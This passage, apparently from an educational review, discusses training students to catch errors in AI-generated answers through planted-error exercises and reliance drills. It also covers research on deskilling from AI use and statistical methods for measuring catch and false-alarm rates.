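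This sounds promising for AI errors, which students can't fully rehearse in advance, but 21 of the 24 studies taught people to use software or search databases, and those people learned from their own mistakes. Software often shows people at once that something has gone wrong. When the task gave clear feedback like this, the average benefit was 0.56, and when it did not, there was no significant benefit. The difference between the two groups of studies fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). A silent error gives no such feedback, so the teacher has to supply it. Otherwise, students who simply explore with a chatbot may not notice the mistakes they were meant to learn from.

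An experiment with firefighters, which Keith and Frese describe but did not include in their averages, involved a task closer to checking an AI. Joung and colleagues (2006) gave some firefighters stories about incidents in which the commander made mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, and gave others stories in which everything went well. Those who had studied mistakes identified more of the problems when both groups read about new incidents. Most of the other research measures how well people learn or perform a task themselves, which is only part of catching somebody else's error.

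### Designing the exercise

#### Which errors to plant

Practice seems to help mainly with the kinds of error it includes, so teachers should plant errors that require different checks. The five kinds described earlier, from misused sources to unsupported conclusions, are a reasonable starting list, and teachers should prioritise the most harmful examples of each.

The easiest way to make a planted error is to ask a language model for one. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to give a convincing false answer with a very short explanation. When asked which disorder goes with a particular heart sound, it named aortic stenosis instead of the correct atrial septal defect. But if every false answer is unusually short, students will learn to distrust short answers. A model told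 to deceive may also add other mistakes, which the teacher has to find before using the answer in class.

A safer method is to take a correct answer and change one thing, either in the advice or in the patient's details. The 84-year-old woman in the earlier example needed one injection of enoxaparin a day instead of the usual two. If her creatinine were 0.8 mg/dL instead of 1.5, her estimated clearance would be about 41 mL/min, and two injections would be right. The teacher can print the same recommendation for both versions of the patient, and it will be right for one and wrong for the other. Students can't tell which is wrong from the style, and they can't succeed by rejecting every plan for an old patient.

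The planted errors also have to be hard enough to teach students something but easy enough to find. Fan and Chang tested their planted errors first and aimed for types that between 20% and 80% of students would catch. A teacher could test a new set on a few students from the year above.

#### How many, and when to make them rare

Errors should make up about half of the answers at first, as the DiagnosUs experiment suggested. Practice like this also tends to make students flag more correct answers as wrong, so the correct answers should be as varied as the wrong ones.

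Students also need practice with rare errors, because errors will be rare at work. The research gives no rule for when to move from frequent errors to rare ones. A sensible time is once the class catches most of the errors and accepts most of the correct answers. Students who still miss half of the errors probably lack the subject knowledge, and they won't gain it from practice with rarer errors.

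#### What to tell students

Students should know that the material contains planted errors, but not where they are. Knowing this makes them more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, as one of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* said about that experiment. Keeping the errors secret would be more realistic, but it would leave students with false information they had no reason to doubt. Practice can still help when students know about the errors. Everyone in the second Berlin experiment knew that the aid could fail, and the trainees who had practised with missed alarms still did much better at first.

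#### Feedback and debriefing

Programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how well they had done. A teacher can give more useful feedback than a score. A student needs to know which fact or check would have exposed each error she missed and, for each false alarm, why the answer was right and what made her doubt it. If she hears only about her misses, she will learn to reject more answers, both right and wrong.

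When errors are common, the student should get this feedback after every answer. Once errors are rare, immediate feedback may make her more reluctant to call an answer wrong, as it did in the visual search research, so the teacher can hold the results back until the end of the session.

The debriefing should cover every planted error, including those nobody marked, and give the correct version of each. In the experiments on the Moses illusion, missing an error damaged people's later memory of facts they had known. Without a correction, a practice session could leave a pharmacy student worse informed about enoxaparin than before.

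### A four-week sequence

Suppose a class of 30 pharmacy students has studied dosing and has an hour a week for practice. They use reference books and databases but no AI, and they write a reason for each answer they reject.

| Week | Material for each student | What students know beforehand | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 answers in six pairs, one of each pair wrong, with the error highlighted | Where the errors are, but not why they are errors | After each pair |
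| 2 | 12 new answers, six wrong, nothing highlighted | About half are wrong | After each answer |
| 3 | 20 answers, four wrong | Some are wrong | At the end |
| 4 | Six quick answers, three wrong, then 40 answers with zero, one or two wrong | The 40 may contain no errors | After each of the six, then at the end |

In the first week, students look at pairs of patients who are given the same advice and explain why it suits one and endangers the other. In the second week, they find the errors themselves. For homework after that session, each student writes a wrong answer, and the teacher uses the best ones in the third week.

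In the fourth week, each student has an hour to check a set of 40 answers. Each lookup takes four minutes, so students can check only 15 answers and have to rank them by how much harm an error in each could do. Ten students get a set with no errors, ten get one error and ten get two, so a student who finds an error can't assume she has finished, and one who finds none may be right. Across the class, there are 30 errors in 1,200 answers, or 2.5%. If the students catch 60% of them, they will miss 12, which gives the whole class something to discuss, including the third whose sets had no errors.

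The next table separates tested choices from those that are only inferences. "Tested" means an experiment compared people with and without that feature, usually in a different kind of task.

| Choice | Tested or inferred | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant several kinds of error | Tested in a spacecraft simulation | Bahner and colleagues found no benefit for a kind of failure missing from training |
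| Highlight errors at first | Tested with probability problems | Novices learned more with highlighting |
| Explain each error | Tested in many subjects | Alemdag and colleagues found larger benefits with explanations |
| Make half of the answers wrong at first | Tested with images of blood cells | People missed fewer rare targets, with more false alarms |
| Start the fourth week with a burst of errors | Tested in visual search | Short periods of common targets reduced later misses |
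| Judge complete answers | Tested with AI-written reports | Fan and Chang found a higher catch rate, though the groups differed in other ways |
| Keep AI out of the session | Inferred | Some students handed the judging back |
| Use the same advice for two patients | Inferred | It removes clues from style |
| Have students write wrong answers | Inferred | Wong measured transfer of learning, not catching AI errors |
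| Reduce errors from 50% to 2.5% | Inferred | Real errors are rare, but no experiment supports this timetable |
| Announce errors without their locations | Inferred | It is honest and still requires a search |
| Delay feedback when errors are rare | Inferred | Immediate feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets in visual search |
| Include sets with no errors | Inferred | Students should not stop after finding one |

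The sequence as a whole is untested. The last step is probably the weakest, because a student may do well in a class where everyone is looking for errors, then go back to accepting answers without checking them the next day. Planting occasional errors in the AI answers she uses for ordinary work would address this directly.

### Unannounced reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues describe a reliance drill, in which an organisation secretly puts a mistake into the AI's advice during normal work and checks whether the user rejects it. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In one of their examples, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error. If a doctor tries to send a faulty reply, the system blocks it and tells her what she missed. If she keeps missing errors, she may have to take a course.

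The proposal has five steps: choose the mistake, assess the risks, run the drill, look for any harm it caused, and correct over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues report no results from real users. They outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would work without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback. The trial would test whether drills reduce over-reliance or merely make students reject good advice.

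If one draft in 1,000 were a drill, a doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails a day would meet one about every ten weeks. That is far too seldom to make errors seem common, so the drills would not replace the frequent errors in classroom practice. They might remind her that errors exist. A hospital could also use the results to estimate how often its doctors as a group let errors through, but one result is weak evidence about an individual. A doctor who catches 80% of errors has about an even chance of missing at least one of three drills.

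A failed drill also doesn't show why the student failed. By the paper's definition, a person is over-reliant if she follows advice on a problem she would have solved better alone. A student who accepts a wrong dose because she never learned the right one doesn't meet that definition, and telling her to be more vigilant won't help. To check whether she knows the material, the teacher can later give her a similar question without the AI's answer.

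#### When a drill is acceptable

The first ethical limit is that drills must not harm other people. Hunter and colleagues would keep them out of live settings where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as the control of nuclear weapons, and would let some doctors suspend them in emergencies. Students need a stricter rule because they are less likely to catch a planted error and may pass it on to a colleague before anyone can step in. Their drills should use only coursework and simulated cases, never real patients or clients' files.

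Drills also involve deceiving students. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may become anxious that they could be tricked at any moment, lose trust in good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. Students can switch easily because they have chatbots on their phones. Debriefing can correct some false lessons, but it comes after the deception.

A teacher can reduce the deception by asking for consent in advance. At the start of term, she can tell students that two or three answers from the course's AI tool will contain planted errors, but that textbooks and lecture notes will not. She can also tell them that she will reveal each error on the day it appears. Everyone should get the correction, including those who didn't use the answer. Students who object could do the announced exercises instead.

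Teachers should also keep drills out of work that decides whether a student graduates. Fan and Chang similarly used ordinary reports instead of theses, because a less effective way of working could have put a student's degree at risk. Taking marks off for a missed error is easier to defend in an announced exercise, where students know what the task is, than in a drill, where the teacher has planted the error and concealed it.

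## Learning the subject while using AI

Practice with planted errors suits students who already know the subject well enough to see why an answer is wrong. Students gain most of that knowledge by doing the work themselves, such as calculating doses or finding out why a program crashes. AI can now do much of this work for them, so they may finish their training with good marks but too little knowledge to catch the AI's mistakes.

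This can happen in three ways, and each needs a different remedy:

- A pharmacist who used to calculate children's doses by hand may lose the skill after years of leaving it to an AI. Researchers call this deskilling, and some practice may reverse it.
- A student who has had an AI since her first week may never acquire the skill. A refresher won't help her, because she still needs the original teaching.
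- A student who learns dosing from the AI's answers may learn its errors as facts. A wrong dose will then look right to her, and she won't know that she needs teaching at all.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to see their code and write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

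The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme produced the research. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but it is large either way (d = 0.74). The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

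The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether participants could find and diagnose faults in code. Debugging is the skill in the quiz closest to catching an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI became better at debugging because they made more mistakes. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI. Some of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so participants had to learn how the library works before they could continue.

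This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately, and Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned the breakdown by question type. The quiz also followed a single short session, so it can't show what happens over a whole degree.

Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
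| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

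The seven participants who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. The four who kept asking it to fix or check their code scored worst and took longest. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so better learners may have asked better questions. A student who works like those four may believe she is practising how to check code when the AI is doing it for her.

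A longer study of checking, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), found a similar problem. Rani and colleagues had people discuss claims with an AI in sessions over four weeks. Participants judged the claims more accurately with the AI's help, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items just after using the AI fell over the four weeks.

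### School mathematics with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

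Students with GPT Base did better than the textbook group during practice, but their grades were 17% lower than that group's once they had to work without the AI. Bastani and colleagues say they had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but students who practised with it learned no more than the textbook group.

Students did not choose their chatbot, so this result is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters than the programmers' habits are. It doesn't show that hints alone made the difference, since GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input.

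Other trials have found similar harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a group of experiments with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In Barcaui's study of 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

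### Learning the AI's mistakes

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In the study, 86 medical students judged whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells, the same task as in the experiments on warnings described earlier. In the first round, half of the students received advice from a simulated AI that was wrong only about samples with a 40–60 split of colours. In the second round, everyone worked without AI. Nobody received feedback in either round.

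| | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on 40–60 samples, first round | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on 40–60 samples, second round | 26% | 1% |
| Evenly split samples given the label the AI had wrongly used, second round | 76% | 39% |

All the students had shown beforehand that they could apply the rule, so the AI had changed how some of them applied it. Students also made the error on evenly split samples, which the AI had never labelled. Those who kept making the error tended to rate the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.63), so they would be unlikely to ask anyone to correct them. The AI's good advice also had a lasting effect, but there was little room for improvement. On the other samples, students who had used the AI made almost no errors in the second round, compared with an error rate of 2% for the rest.

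This AI was wrong about one sample in six, far more often than a good current tool. But rarer errors can follow an equally consistent pattern. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of dosing answers wrong, nearly always for old patients with low body weight and failing kidneys. A student who learns from it will see the same wrong dose whenever it answers a question about such a patient, and may later approve that dose because it matches what she remembers. The experiment shows only that this kind of learning can happen, because judging coloured cells for a few minutes is very different from studying pharmacology for a year.

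### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics now use an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In her review, Sánchez reports the results of a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors in four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI.

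The fall surprised the researchers, who told The Hospitalist that all of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could be because good doctors had more skill to lose, but chance alone would also tend to produce this pattern, since an unusually high rate is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

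A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
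| Six with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was gone than before they had it. However, the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial could have missed a loss almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

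Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may have found different results because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully because they were used to having help. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and a period without AI might be enough to correct it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI while they had it, so perhaps they had never relied on it much.

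### When AI helps students learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result to Shen and Tamkin's. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points above the other group's 50.0%, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

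Most of the students who used AI had it explain things, and their gains lasted. Those who had it do the writing produced better essays than average on the day but not a week later. This second group had perhaps only seven people, and again the students had chosen how to use the AI.

The two experiments used the same AI model and time limit, so these can't explain the difference, but the instructions might. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly by results. A student with an assignment due at midnight is in much the same position as the programmers.

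The experiments also tested different things. The undergraduates' tests covered facts and concepts, which a student can learn from an explanation, but she may become good at debugging only by practising it. AI explanations may therefore improve exam results without improving students' ability to catch errors.

Purpose-built AI tutors have had mixed results. In a college physics course, Kestin and colleagues found that students learned substantially more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 American middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that guides students with questions. The gains were much smaller, at 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in test scores. Students consulted the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

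Asher and colleagues tested a tutor that gave help without being asked. They had 400 adults write equations for problems about fences. After a wrong answer, some participants saw the correct equation, with or without an explanation, and others had to work towards it by answering the AI's questions. The participants who answered questions corrected 64% of their errors this way, and later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar problems than those who had read explanations. They did no better on other kinds of problem, and their practice took nearly twice as long.

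Averages across studies are harder to interpret. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Gu and Yan of 19 studies, which found that AI improved academic performance on average but that results varied widely. Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, could not explain the variation by discipline, length of course, type of task or version of the model. It also matters whether students still had the AI when researchers measured their performance, because in a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's results with AI overstated how well they did later without it.

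Together, the experiments suggest that students learn more when they attempt the work first, ask for explanations or hints instead of solutions, and correct their own mistakes. The evidence is strongest for withholding solutions, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the two chatbots. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, everyone attempted each problem first, so the results support guided correction but can't show whether attempting it first made a difference.

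### When to introduce AI into a course

Students could learn the subject before using AI, use AI from the start but only after attempting each task themselves, or alternate between periods with and without it. Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements over a whole degree, so the choice rests on indirect evidence.

#### Subject first

Teaching the subject before introducing AI protects students while they know least. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones. This suggests that people need some expertise before they can learn from an AI's drafts.

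However, one early period without AI is unlikely to be enough. The programmers who learned Trio had years of experience, but they still learned less when they had AI because Trio was new to them. A pharmacy student who spends her first year without AI will be a beginner again when she starts learning about children's doses in her third year.

Students who start using AI later also start practising how to judge it later. In the trial by Fan and Chang, students who judged AI drafts became better at finding errors than students who had no AI. Pedersen and colleagues even recommend giving colonoscopy AI to trainees first, because trainees benefit most while using it, but their argument is about finding growths in current patients rather than about learning.

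A ban is also hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students now spend less time on maths problems that AI can solve, but only when nobody supervises them. It also reports that they remember less of the material in supervised tests. A rule against AI in homework may therefore mainly affect the students who would have used it carefully.

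#### AI from the start, after an attempt

In *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026) recommend that a medical student pick out the relevant signs and symptoms, list possible diagnoses and justify them before consulting an AI. She then compares its answer with hers. They also suggest oral exams without AI, partly because graduates may work in places with no reliable internet. The article proposes these methods but does not test them.

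*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing training with AI from the start. It compares three doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI to three who learned without it. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did alone and without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI-trained doctors learned to examine the bowel more thoroughly because the AI alerted them so often.

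Each group had three doctors, and they weren't randomly assigned, so the difference could easily reflect who the doctors were. The result also may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot can give a finished diagnosis, while the colonoscopy AI pointed to places worth examining as the trainee kept searching.

Students may also skip the attempt or type in a token answer. Few students used Khanmigo when they needed it, so assignments probably have to require both the attempt and the comparison.

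#### Alternating

Regular work without AI lets students practise recalling what they know and lets the teacher see what they can do alone. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) compared ways of studying over seven weeks after the same lesson. Students who had to recall the material at intervals did better than those who used AI to study however they liked. This supports spaced recall, although the experiment did not compare practice with AI to practice without it.

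Supervised tests without AI can also reveal differences between students that don't show in coursework. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one used it to support practice and the other to avoid practising. The results suggest that qualifying rounds without AI admit the first kind of programmer and exclude the second. No research has established how often students need periods without AI.

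#### An order for each topic

These arrangements conflict less if a teacher applies them to each topic instead of to the whole degree. To learn about enoxaparin, the pharmacy student could start in class without AI, estimating kidney function and choosing doses for several patients. She could then ask an AI to explain what she got wrong, and correct her own answers before seeing a full solution. A few weeks later, she would work through new cases under supervision, again without AI. Once she can do that reliably, she could start judging complete plans written by an AI for such patients, while still working without AI on topics she has just begun.

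This order is an inference from the experiments, and nobody has tested it. The riskiest step is the AI's explanation, which may contain a mistake the student can't yet spot. She should check it against the drug's label or her textbook before she tries to remember it.

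## Testing whether a student can catch rare errors

A teacher cannot tell from ordinary marks whether her students can catch an AI's mistakes. If a tool is wrong once in 100 answers, a student who accepts every answer is right 99% of the time but catches no errors. A useful test has to score students separately on the AI's wrong answers and its right ones, and include errors at a much higher rate than the tool normally makes them.

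### What to record

Ana and Ben, two pharmacy students, judge the same ten dosing answers from an AI. Two of the answers are wrong.

| Answers | Truth | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | Right | Accepts all | Accepts all |
| 7 and 8 | Right | Accepts both | Rejects both |
| 9 | Wrong: adult dose for a small child | Accepts | Rejects: "this is an adult dose" |
| 10 | Wrong: dose too high for failing kidneys | Accepts | Rejects: "this dose looks too low" |

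Both students judged eight of the ten answers correctly. Ana caught none of the errors (a 0% catch rate) and raised no false alarms. Ben caught all of them (100%) but raised false alarms on two of the eight right answers (25%). If they kept these rates over 10,000 answers with 100 errors, Ana would be correct 99% of the time and Ben about 75%, so Ana would rank far ahead on overall accuracy despite catching no errors.

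A catch rate can also mislead when it is reported without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct work that is rejected. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) gave 12 AI models worked calculations from medical physics, such as radiation doses for cancer patients. Half of the calculations contained a planted error. Mistral Large 3 caught 96% of the errors and GPT-6 Luna caught 90%, but Mistral also rejected 67% of the correct calculations, compared with Luna's 3%. Nusrat subtracts the false-alarm rate from the catch rate to get Youden's J, which is 0.29 for Mistral and 0.87 for Luna. J gives the two rates equal weight, treating missed errors and false alarms as equally bad, so a teacher should report both rates separately as well.

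The reason for each mark matters as well. Ben rejected answer 10 because he thought the dose was too low, so his correction would have made the dose more dangerous. When Nusrat's models received only a calculation's final result, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised 16 false alarms and each time proposed replacing the right value with a wrong one. Students should therefore write down what is wrong and what the answer should be.

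Confidence ratings give more information than yes-or-no answers. The experts in *EduPanel* rated how far they agreed with each of the AI's scores, from 1 to 5. Their catch rate of 44% counts only ratings of 1 or 2, so it depends on that cut-off. The full ratings can be compared without one. When a planted error and a correct score are picked at random, the experts agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A teacher could ask students for the probability that each answer is wrong, then average these separately for wrong and right answers. A single average over all answers would again favour the student who writes "1%" every time.

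A correct final answer doesn't prove that a student noticed an error. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 315 conversations that university students had with ChatGPT-4 during quizzes in autumn 2023. They recorded whether ChatGPT was correct and relevant, whether the student followed its advice, and whether the student's final answer was right. ChatGPT was wrong in 56 conversations. Students followed it in 30 of these, yet 17 of the 30 final answers were right. A teacher who looked only at final answers would have counted all 17 as caught errors. Some of the 17 may be mislabelled, since another language model did most of the labelling.

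### How many errors a test needs

The number of errors needed to estimate a catch rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly

errors needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the true catch rate and m is the margin of error either way. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 errors.

| Errors in the test | Margin either way | Answers needed if 1% are wrong | Answers needed if 25% are wrong |
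| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 28 points | 1,200 | 48 |
| 24 | 20 points | 2,400 | 96 |
| 96 | 10 points | 9,600 | 384 |

At four minutes an answer, checking 9,600 answers would take 640 hours, so the errors have to be planted.

Even with planted errors, one student's score is only a rough measure of how well she catches them. If she catches six out of 12, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. The margin of error for the difference between two such tests is about 40 percentage points, so an improvement from six to nine, or 25 points, could easily be luck. Twelve errors are enough to give her useful feedback but too few to certify that she is safe.

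A class average can be much more precise than one student's score. With 30 students facing 12 errors each, the margin would be about 5 points if all 360 judgements were independent. They aren't independent when everyone faces the same 12 errors, because some errors are much harder to catch than others, as they were for the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. If catch rates for individual errors typically differ from the average by 25 points, a test with 12 errors estimates how the class would do on other errors only to within about 14 points, however many students take it. Drawing each student's 12 errors from a pool of 60 would reduce this margin to about 6 points.

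The test also needs plenty of right answers. A student who accepts all 36 right answers in a 48-answer test could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 8%. At 8%, a student who catches 60% of the errors made by a tool that is wrong 1% of the time would raise about 13 false alarms for every real error she found.

Some planted errors are so easy to spot that they don't test subject knowledge. Nusrat worked out that a checker who calculated nothing and just flagged any result outside the usual range would catch 37% of the planted errors, with 5% false alarms, because more than half of the errors changed the result by over 20%. A teacher can get a similar baseline by giving the test to a few students who haven't taken the course.

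The answer key can be wrong too. *EduPanel* altered 34 of the AI's scores but had to discard eight that were not valid errors. After testing the models, Nusrat found that some questions about radiation shielding conflicted with the official report or left out a necessary detail, so some models had lost marks for following the report. A second expert should check both the planted errors and the answers that are supposed to be right.

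### Searching under suspicion

A student who knows that a test contains errors will keep looking until she finds some. If every third answer is wrong, she will soon realise this without being told. Such a test measures how well she searches when she is suspicious, which is only part of what she needs at work.

The table compares the error rates in several trials described earlier with the rates of AI tools that nobody had tampered with.

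| Source | AI output | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trials** | | |
| Puppart and Aru | Answers to maths puzzles | 50% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnostic advice, group with planted errors | 50% |
| Pitts and colleagues | Programming recommendations | 43% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Suggestions about meals | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammogram ratings | 24% |
| **Tools in student use** | | |
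| Zheng and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 in quizzes, 2023 | 18% |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 feedback on a mock exam | 7% |
| **Benchmarks, 2026** | | |
| Kelly and colleagues | Five best models on easy prompts | 2% to 4% |
| Nusrat | Four best models on medical physics | Under 1% |

Participants in several of these trials had good reason to be suspicious. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time, and few people would keep using a tool that unreliable.

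An overall error rate can also hide a cluster of mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 94% of Nusrat's calculations right but failed 19 of 20 questions about how long to run a treatment beam, leaving out a correction for distance. In the exam feedback that Herklotz and colleagues studied, 13 of the 38 tasks had no errors, while one mistake about a variable's scale appeared 30 times. A test that spreads its errors evenly will not show how a student copes when a usually reliable tool keeps failing on one topic.

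Some results from trials with many errors should still apply to ordinary use, where errors are rare. If two groups check the same mix of right and wrong answers and one catches more errors without raising more false alarms, that group is probably better at telling wrong answers from right ones. This advantage should last when errors become rare, because rarity mostly changes how much evidence people need before they call an answer wrong. Errors that people often miss even when they are suspicious will probably be hard to catch at work too.

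Catch rates and false-alarm rates measured on a test with many errors don't carry over to work where errors are rare. Both will probably be lower there. Nusrat estimated that if only 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from the seven weaker models, when shown only the final result, would point to a real error. This assumes that the models' two rates would stay the same, which is plausible for a model that receives each calculation as a separate query, because it can't get used to errors being rare the way students can.

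More reliable tools may also make people less attentive. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) found that people in a driving simulator trusted an automated system more when it was more reliable, but were less aware of what was happening around them. A test with an unreliable tool may therefore overstate how alert students will be with a reliable one.

### Good, mediocre and misleading predictions

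Morey, Rayo and Woods tested how people respond as an AI's predictions get better or worse. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked with no AI help, the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, its notes on relevant data, or both. They could always see the patient's vital signs and test results.

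In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages are the change in participants' concern ratings relative to how well they distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. If they had rated emergencies three points higher than other cases on average, a 100% decline would mean that the AI had shifted their ratings by about three points in the wrong direction.

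Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference, even when the notes didn't support the prediction. Some of the misleading predictions were for patients whom nurses judged easily without AI, so lack of subject knowledge cannot fully explain the harm.

An average would hide this harm almost completely. If 99 predictions in 100 improved performance by 60% and one made it 108% worse, performance would still improve by 58% on average. The researchers therefore propose two minimum requirements, which Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises. Organisations should test people and AI together, and should do so with the AI performing at every level from strong to weak.

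A teacher can meet the second requirement by including mediocre answers, such as a plan with the right drug and dose but no mention of monitoring, and reporting results separately for each level of answer quality. The study provides little evidence about qualified staff, because only 12 participants were licensed nurses.

### Estimating how reliable a tool is

Students also need a rough idea of how often a tool is wrong, since this affects how much checking is worthwhile. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examined how people's estimates of an automated aid's reliability change as they see more of its output and as its errors become more or less noticeable. It considered both whether the estimates follow changes in reliability and whether they are accurate. A student who guesses that two tools are wrong 10% and 20% of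 the time, when the true rates are 2% and 4%, has ranked them correctly but overestimated both error rates fivefold.

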